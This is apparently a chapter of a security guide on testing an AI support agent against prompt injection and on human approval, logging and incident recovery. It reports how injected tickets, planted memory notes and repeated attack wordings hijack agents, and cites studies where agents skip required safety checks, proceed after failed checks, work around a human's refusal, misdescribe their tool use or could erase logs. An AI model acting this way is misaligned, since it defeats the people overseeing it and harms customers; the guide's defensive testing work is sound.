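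## Testing whether the workflow resists hijacking

The retailer now has a design, a table of permissions and an approved list of tools. It still doesn't know whether an attacker can hijack the finished workflow, that is, make it do something the retailer has forbidden. To find out, the team has to try to cause each forbidden outcome. It also has to check that honest customers still get help.

### What to measure

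The team needs three numbers:

- attack success rate = attacks that reach a forbidden outcome ÷ attacks attempted
- completion rate = legitimate tasks finished correctly ÷ legitimate tasks attempted
- false block rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests made

The attack success rate means little on its own, because an agent that does nothing scores zero. Weak models can also look secure because they are incapable. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models and found that the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack. The weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection worked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can detect this by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't do the task even then, a failed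 attack isn't evidence that it resists hijacking.

A filter with a false block rate that sounds low can still turn away many honest customers. If one ticket in 10,000 is malicious and the filter blocks 2% of honest tickets, it will turn away about 200 honest customers for every malicious ticket it receives.

The harmless requests in the test should include some that look like injections, such as "call me after five". Otherwise a defence that ignored every instruction in a ticket would score well. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a benchmark, AgentDyn, that can expose this fault because it includes helpful instructions from third parties. In the retailer's design, the code passes some tickets to staff. The team should count these separately because they are neither completed tasks nor refusals.

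A test also needs a reliable way to tell what happened. Hao and Tan judge each run by the recorded tool calls and the state of the system, because an agent's account can omit or misdescribe the tools it used. For the support workflow, the test program should check the outgoing mail and billing records. Using another language model as judge is risky, since an injection that works on the agent may also work on the judge.

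### Turning the three requirements into tests

The retailer's data map led to three requirements, each with a simple test. The fuller tests below also cover some less obvious ways to break each requirement.

| Requirement | Test | The workflow passes if |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket's text can never determine the address an email goes to | Call the email tool directly with another customer's address, a misspelt address and two addresses at once | No message leaves for any address except the one on the account |
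| Notes from one customer's tickets never enter the context of another customer's ticket | Save a unique phrase in one invented customer's notes, then open tickets for a second customer, including one that quotes the first customer's number | The phrase appears in no context assembled for the second customer |
| No request to the model provider contains an access token or a card number | Send an invalid but correctly formatted card number in the ticket, with and without spaces, and in a text attachment; give the tools a fake token | Neither the card number nor the token appears in any outgoing request |

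A single failure is enough to fail a test. Ordinary code enforces the first two rules, so the result doesn't depend on what the model writes, and repeating the same test would add nothing. It is more useful to look for another path to the same outcome, such as an old function that emails receipts without going through the new email tool.

A test can confirm only part of the third requirement, namely that access tokens stay out of the context. The card filter catches only the formats its developers thought of, and a customer may send a photograph of the card. The team therefore has to estimate how many card numbers get past the filter by running it on a sample of old tickets and checking the output by hand.

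No rule outside the models fully prevents the reader model from misreading a ticket or the writer model from describing a £40 refund as £400, so the team also has to run a large sample of tickets and count these mistakes.

A sample with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

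p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 300 attacks without a success, the team can be about 95% confident that the attack success rate is below 1%, but only for attacks like the ones it tried.

The team can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the code as if an attacker already controlled the reader model. In place of the model, a test program submits every valid form and checks that none leads to a forbidden outcome. The example with ten orders and 20 call times had at most 6,400 valid forms, so testing them all at one second each would take less than two hours.

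### What public tests have found

AgentDojo was an early test of how well agents that use tools resist hijacking. In its first version, Debenedetti and colleagues combined 97 legitimate tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, set in office work, workplace chat, travel booking and banking. Every model completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding an attack detector reduced this to 8%. For most models, the share of tasks completed also fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack, so an injection can stop an agent from doing its job even if it steals nothing.

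Those results describe models from 2024. They also depend on a few generic attacks, and the researchers expected others to add stronger ones.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules in 44 simulated jobs, for a share of $171,800 in prizes. The company Gray Swan AI hosted the competition, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and for every forbidden behaviour, at least one attack worked against each model.

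Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. For forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%, respectively. These rates depend heavily on whether a trial is a session or a single attempt. Across all attacks, 12.7% of sessions ended in a success, but only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. A single attack broke 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks broke nearly all of them for most models. Larger or more capable models were not consistently safer.

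Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a follow-up competition with a harder task in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

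Overall, about 3.2% of attempts succeeded, almost the same rate as in 2025. The second competition used different models and scenarios, allowed only indirect attacks and usually required the attacker to hide the harm, so models may have improved despite the similar rates.

The competition made attacks easier than they would normally be, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. They didn't test attacks that build up over several turns. Some of the team worked for developers whose models were tested, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

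### What the developers report

AI developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. The results are useful for comparing models within one test, but percentages from different cards often can't be compared.

OpenAI's October 2026 results for GPT-6 Sol show the same weakness as the 2025 competition. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% for resisting direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found a similar gap for an earlier OpenAI model. The indirect score is more relevant to any agent that reads other people's emails and files.

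Anthropic's cards report large improvements. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark for prompt injection. Fable 5, released the same day, is in effect the same model for this purpose. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of that card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Both figures come from the same kind of test, so the fivefold improvement is meaningful.

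Comparisons over a longer period are less exact. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attacks from the 2025 competition's benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time, and that the rate stayed near zero after 100 attempts. In 2025, most models had failed almost completely within 100 attempts. The newer test used 19 scenarios and the older one 44, but the difference in results is so large that it probably reflects real progress. It is less clear how much of that progress would hold against new attacks written for the newer model.

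The setting can matter as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A good result in coding is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle a retailer's tickets safely.

The follow-up competition tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, so its result is a poor guide to Google's current models. Buyers should look for results on the exact model they plan to use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on prompt injection, as does Anthropic's November card for its 5.2 models, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A system card can't replace the retailer's own tests, because no developer has tested the retailer's tools and instructions.

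### One attempt or a hundred

Attackers rarely have to stop after one attempt. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 100, this gives the 63% mentioned earlier. The attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. Reducing p to 0.1% raises that to 693 attempts, which is an improvement but still a small obstacle if the attacker can submit tickets automatically and for free. An external control that works reduces p to zero for the outcome it covers, so the number of attempts no longer matters.

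The formula holds only if attempts are independent, and attacks often aren't. Suppose 1% of possible wordings always fool a model and the other 99% never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who tries 100 different wordings has about a 63% chance, and can then reuse the one that worked and succeed every time.

The formula predicts a much higher success rate than was reported for Opus 4.6. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. VentureBeat reports success rates within 200 attempts of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Some of the test cases were probably much harder to break than others, so extra attempts on the hard ones achieved little.

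But attackers who learn from their failures can raise their success rate. In the follow-up competition, successes still rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. Participants could switch between models and scenarios, though, so a determined attacker with one target might still improve despite this steady overall rate.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that attacks often worked on several models, particularly models from the same developer. Two models that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 0.01% if their mistakes were independent, but could still miss 1% if the same wording fools both. If the retailer adds a second model to check the first, the team should therefore measure how often attacks get past both, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

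### Testers who know the defence

Defences that did well on fixed tests have failed against attackers who adapted to them, as Nasr and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Dziemian and colleagues cite that work as a reason to repeat their competition with new scenarios and current models.

The retailer's testers should therefore know how the defence works. A real attacker will know less at first, but may have months to find out. The testers should see the form, the fixed procedures and the result of each attempt, and have time to change their approach. They should also be able to put text anywhere an outsider could, including attachments, the address fields in customer records and the scheduler's replies.

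The team should decide in advance how many attempts the testers get, and report the share of forbidden outcomes they reach after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Otherwise the records could show "no successful attacks" whether the testers worked for an afternoon or a month.

Every attack that works should become a permanent test, so that the same weakness can't return unnoticed. But passing those tests becomes weaker evidence over time, because the developers will have fixed the workflow with those attacks in mind. The organisers of the 2025 competition planned to keep their benchmark private for this reason. The retailer can likewise withhold some attacks from the people who build the workflow.

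### When a protection stops working

An agent can also skip a security step without any malicious instruction. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) studies what happens when a protective service fails in the middle of a task. In one example, an agent has to scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it, but the scanner is unavailable. The agent looks for another way to finish and uploads the report unscanned. An attacker who can overload the scanner could benefit from this without sending the agent any instructions.

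The researchers ran seven models on 12 tasks involving file changes, uploads and database queries, for 756 runs in total. They made the protective service fail in some runs and introduced faults at random in others.

| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Protection missing at some point | Protection dropped after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 3.6% |
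| Faults in the protective service | 249 | 49.4% | 16.5% |

In 39 of the 50 runs where an agent dropped a protection after a fault, it still finished the task. A test that checked only whether the report arrived would have passed those 39 runs. Agents also skipped required protections in a third of the runs where nothing had gone wrong (first row), which is just as worrying.

The models included older ones such as GPT-4o mini but no flagship models from late 2026, so these rates may be too high for current systems. Results also varied greatly by model. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with a targeted fault, while GPT-4.1 mini often left it out from the start.

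Clearer error messages did not reliably fix the problem. In a second experiment, agents went ahead with unprotected operations in 68 runs even after receiving authentic, signed confirmation that the check had not succeeded.

Ma and colleagues then used a program outside the model to enforce the requirement. The program refused any sensitive operation whose protection was missing. Across 864 planned runs, all 97 losses of protection occurred in the third that lacked this program. The researchers point out that a correctly built program should produce this result, so it doesn't prove that the program in every real system would be free of gaps.

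Blocking left some tasks unfinished, so these tests should also measure the completion rate. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed only 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone, but 21 of 33 when the program also explained another way to meet the requirement. For DeepSeek Flash, the same explanation raised safe completions from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35.

In the retailer's design, fixed code chooses the steps, so the model can't take this kind of detour. A developer can still build one into the code, for instance by letting a ticket through if the card filter takes too long. The team should therefore switch off each protection in turn, including the card filter, the permission service and the check on the scheduler's tool list, and test the workflow against the same requirements. If the filter is down, the ticket has to wait or go to staff, and no card number may reach the model provider.

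The team should also test withdrawing a permission while a task is running. In scripted tests by Ma and colleagues, 112 operations relied on outdated permissions. A version of their program that rechecked permissions immediately before each operation refused all 112, while a version that didn't recheck allowed them all.

### When to run each test

The tests build up in three stages.

| Stage | What the team tests | What stops the work |
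|---|---|---|
| First sprint | The three requirements, every valid form, and each protection switched off in turn, all with invented customers | Any forbidden outcome |
| Each change of model, instructions or tool | All of the above, plus a sample of attacks and honest tickets | Any forbidden outcome, or a completion or false block rate outside the agreed limit |
| Before wider release | All of the above, plus testers who know the design and a larger set of old tickets | A new route to a forbidden outcome, or a rate of lesser mistakes above the agreed limit |

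In the first sprint, the team tests the parts that exist and adds the others as it builds them. It can also run a few dozen invented tickets to estimate the completion rate, but that estimate is too rough to use as a limit.

A change of model requires running the whole set of tests, even if the code hasn't changed. AWS considers traditional regression testing, which checks that old functions still work after a change, necessary but insufficient for models. It recommends adding behavioural tests and deliberate attacks, and continuing the attacks on agents already in use.

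Small samples can hide a real decline. If the old model completed 45 of 50 tickets and the new one completes 42, the difference could easily be due to chance. To reliably detect a fall from 90% to 85%, the team needs roughly 700 tickets for each model. It can use fewer if it gives both models the same tickets and examines those where the results differ.

The agreed limits should reflect the harm each mistake would do. If testers can get the reader model to request an unwanted call in 3 of 300 attempts, the retailer may accept that, since the customer can decline the call. The same rate would be unacceptable for sending one customer's address to another, and the team should add an external control instead of trying to improve the model's score.

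## Human approval, logs and recovery

Some mistakes will reach customers even if the workflow passes every test, because the agreed limits allow a few. If a mistake would do serious harm and no fixed rule can prevent it, the retailer can make the workflow wait for a person's approval. The retailer also needs records of what happened and a way to repair the damage when that person approves a mistake.

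### Which actions should wait

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact and reversibility, and requiring human approval where an error would have serious consequences. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval. If the agent made that decision, an attacker could plant an instruction that stops it from requesting approval.

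| Action | If it goes wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Book a call | Staff or the customer can cancel it | The program |
| Refund a duplicate charge to the original card | The money is hard to get back, but billing limits the amount | Staff at first, later the program |
| Send an email | Nobody can recall it | Staff at first, later the program |
| Pay compensation beyond the overcharge | No formula limits the amount | Staff, always |
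| Change the email address on an account | An intruder could receive everything the retailer sends | Staff, always |
| Delete log entries | Evidence disappears | A manager outside the support team, always |

### How often people approve without checking

NIST warns of consent fatigue and compares it to an attack in which someone who has stolen a password sends approval requests to the owner's phone until the owner accepts one. An agent that asks for approval too often can also train people to click "allow", even without an attacker. The records then show that a person accepted responsibility for an action they never considered. AWS warns that people approve requests reflexively when they get too many, and that liability shifts to reviewers who were "placed in a position to fail".

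Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A controlled study gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

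The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also published the results to support a new default in which a model, rather than the user, reviews commands. That model blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Other evidence suggests that people approve agents' actions too easily. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the approval was automatic, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, so a company shouldn't assume it shows growing trust.

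In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Another group set standing rules first, but chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

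Some of these actions were minor, and Yan recruited part of the second group separately, so the difference between the groups is less certain than the high approval rates. But an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so the retailer's team should choose "allow" or "never" wherever it can decide in advance.

NIST also mentions "flight plans", which let a person approve a plan instead of each step. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they probably read plans more carefully. But they may have rejected many plans because they disliked the approach rather than because they noticed a danger.

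### What the reviewer has to see

Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so an approval prompt that shows only this step gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used cases like this to compare four approval screens. Each of 80 volunteers saw one type of screen and made 12 decisions.

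| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's combined effect stated just above the decision buttons | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

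Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of reorganising the same facts is uncertain, because the adjusted difference in unsafe approvals could be zero. Half of the requests were malicious, so the volunteers had more reason to be alert than a support worker who might see one bad request a month. They still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, even with the best screen.

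Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracked which data had gone into each file and blocked forbidden or unclear actions. It cut the number of unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. A company should therefore use software to block the actions it can recognise as forbidden, and have people review only the cases that need judgement.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends showing reviewers the operation, its inputs, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. For the £40 refund, a support worker should see both charges, any earlier refund, the card, the rule that allows the payment and the ticket that started it. Ordinary code should take the payment details from the billing system, because an explanation from a model that has read the ticket could be part of the attack.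 The approval should cover only what the worker saw, so changing the amount would require a new approval.

When a person refuses an agent's action, the refusal also has to cover other ways of doing the same thing. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued another way. If a support worker refuses a refund, the retailer's program should block any further refund on that order until a person reopens the case.

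Carefully reviewing all four tool calls for a ticket, at 33 seconds per decision, would take more than two minutes. If the agent handles one ticket a minute, the retailer would need three people doing nothing else. If only one ticket in 20 contains an action that has to wait for approval, a single reviewer would make one decision every 20 minutes.

### Widening autonomy one operation at a time

AWS recommends recording what the agent proposed, what the person decided and what happened next. If these records show that people consistently agree with the agent on an operation, the company can move from approving it beforehand to reviewing it afterwards, and eventually let the agent do it alone.

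Agreement is weak evidence if people approve by reflex. Suppose 5% of proposed refunds are wrong and staff catch 13.6% of the errors, like Anthropic's testers. Out of 300 refunds, 15 would be wrong, and staff would reject about

15 × 0.136 ≈ 2.

The records would show more than 99% agreement, so the retailer needs somebody to check refunds independently against the billing records. It can also add fake requests to the queue that staff should refuse, with the payment step disconnected, and count how many they catch.

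For refunds, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | What moves refunds back a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approve every refund | 300 independently checked refunds with no errors, and staff who catch most of the invented requests | – |
| The program pays, and staff check every refund the next day | 1,000 more refunds with no errors | Any wrong refund |
| The program pays, and staff check one refund in 20 | None, because the checks continue | Any wrong refund, or a new model |

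By the formula used for testing, 300 refunds without an error suggest an error rate below 1%, and 1,000 suggest one below 0.3%. These estimates apply only if future tickets resemble past ones, and an attacker who finds a weakness can suddenly change the error rate.

Each type of operation needs its own track record, because an agent's success with refunds is weak evidence that it will handle emails well. Organizations should also be quicker to reduce an agent's access than to expand it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

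### What the logs must record

One ticket can produce log entries in the ticket system, billing, email and the scheduler. Every service has to record the same ticket number so that the entries can be linked. The entry for the £40 refund might contain the following.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| User | Ticket 5012, from customer 1182's account |
| Agent | Support agent, version 14, including its model, instructions and tools |
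| Delegation | Permission from the main program to the billing procedure to refund up to £40 on this order |
| Data read | The ticket, the order's two charges and its refund history |
| Action | A £40 refund to the original card, with billing's confirmation number |
| Rule applied | Total refunds may not exceed the overcharge; result: allowed |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that developers log the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. This can give investigators clues, but a model's explanation may not be the real reason for its action, so the recorded tool calls are better evidence.

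Many companies can't yet reconstruct such a chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. In the other organisations, an agent may act with valid credentials even though nobody can connect the action to a task that a person authorised.

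Logs can look legitimate after a compromise because the agent acts under its own identity. If a malicious ticket causes the original agent to refund the wrong order, the billing log shows a valid token and a permitted amount. Only the record of what the agent had read connects the refund to the ticket. Even that record may not help if an intruder sends an ordinary request from a customer's hacked email account. The retailer should therefore compare its logs with outside evidence, such as the payment company's records and customers' complaints.

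An agent that can edit its logs can remove evidence of what it did, whether because an attacker tells it to or because it is tidying up files. AWS compares giving an agent this access to letting employees edit their own audit logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete entries until a person has reviewed it.

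A chain of hashes makes later changes easier to detect. For entry i, the logging program stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ + entryᵢ),

where H is the hash function and + joins the previous hash to the new entry. Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the retailer should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that the logging program can't change. The chain also can't show whether an entry was true when the program wrote it.

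Complete logs collect personal data and secrets from every service, which makes them attractive to thieves. Other text records can also contain secrets. In the August 2025 Drift thefts, attackers stole the text of support cases from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. They obtained 104 Cloudflare API tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise*.

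The retailer can reduce this risk by logging references instead of copies. An entry might record that the agent read the phone number in version 7 of customer 1182's record, but not the number itself. Investigators can look up the number if the database keeps old versions. This reduces the amount of sensitive data in the logs, but investigations take longer and depend on a second system. The retailer also has to restrict access to the logs and decide when to delete them.

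### Recovering from a compromise

Suppose the retailer had launched its original agent, which could email any address and load free-text notes from other customers' tickets. At 6 p.m. an attacker uses a ticket to plant the false note about the accounts department's email address. A support worker notices it at 9 the next morning, after the agent has handled 900 more tickets.

| Step | With preparation | Without preparation |
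|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the agent | Staff block its tools with an outside switch and take over its tickets | Staff may have to shut down the whole support system |
| 2. Revoke its access | Staff cancel the agent's own tokens | If it shares a login, staff lose access too |
| 3. Find what it read and sent | The logs show which tickets loaded the false note and what followed | **Impossible to do reliably** |
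| 4. Clear the memory | Staff delete the false note and any notes that may derive from it | Staff have to delete every note |
| 5. Undo changes | Staff cancel calls and restore earlier versions of any altered data | **Impossible for data with no earlier version**, though staff can still cancel calls |
| 6. Tell those affected | The retailer tells each customer what leaked | The retailer has to warn everyone |

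The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises disabling an abused agent's tools or making them read-only, and choosing reversible measures. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may shut down too much if they can't see how far an incident has spread. A switch for each tool would let the retailer stop emails while staff continue to look up orders.

Stopping an agent doesn't shut out an attacker who has copied its credentials. Short-lived tokens will soon expire, but staff still have to replace the model provider's key and any passwords the agent could have read. After the Drift thefts, Google told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Says Customer Support Data Impacted In Salesloft Drift Breach*. Cloudflare replaced all 104 stolen tokens even though it had found no suspicious activity involving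 them.

Staff should copy the agent's memory and current context before resetting anything. Akto, a security vendor, says teams often skip this step and lose the only evidence of what happened.

**Tracing the damage.** Staff first list every ticket where the agent loaded the false note. They then list the notes it saved during those tickets, find later tickets where it loaded any of those notes, and repeat until they find nothing new. Some of these notes will be harmless, but it is safer to treat them all as suspect until somebody checks them. Reinstalling the agent's software would leave the false note in place.

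The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, includes a playbook for attacks on memory. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* describes the playbooks as covering detection, triage, containment and recovery, so the retailer can adapt one.

**Undoing changes.** Vanlightly's *Remediation* recommends preparing for mistakes by recording each operation before carrying it out and keeping earlier versions of data. With these measures, the retailer can restore an altered record but can't recall a sent email. It can only ask the recipient to delete the email, which won't work if the recipient is an attacker.

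A delay before sending lets staff cancel some emails. If the program holds each email for ten minutes, staff who stop the agent at 9 a.m. can still cancel those from about the last ten tickets. The emails from the other 890 have already gone, so a delay is most useful alongside alerts that reveal a problem within minutes.

Under the GDPR, a company normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Cloudflare informed affected customers by email and through notices on its dashboard. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), attackers stole Cloudflare's data between 12 and 17 August, and Cloudflare was first warned on 23 August, so a company may not learn of a breach until days after the theft.

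The retailer should rehearse these steps with a harmless false note and invented customers, and time how long staff take to find every ticket the note affected. After a real incident, the agent should restart with staff approving every email and refund. The team can then fix the weakness, add the attack to its permanent tests and begin collecting evidence again.
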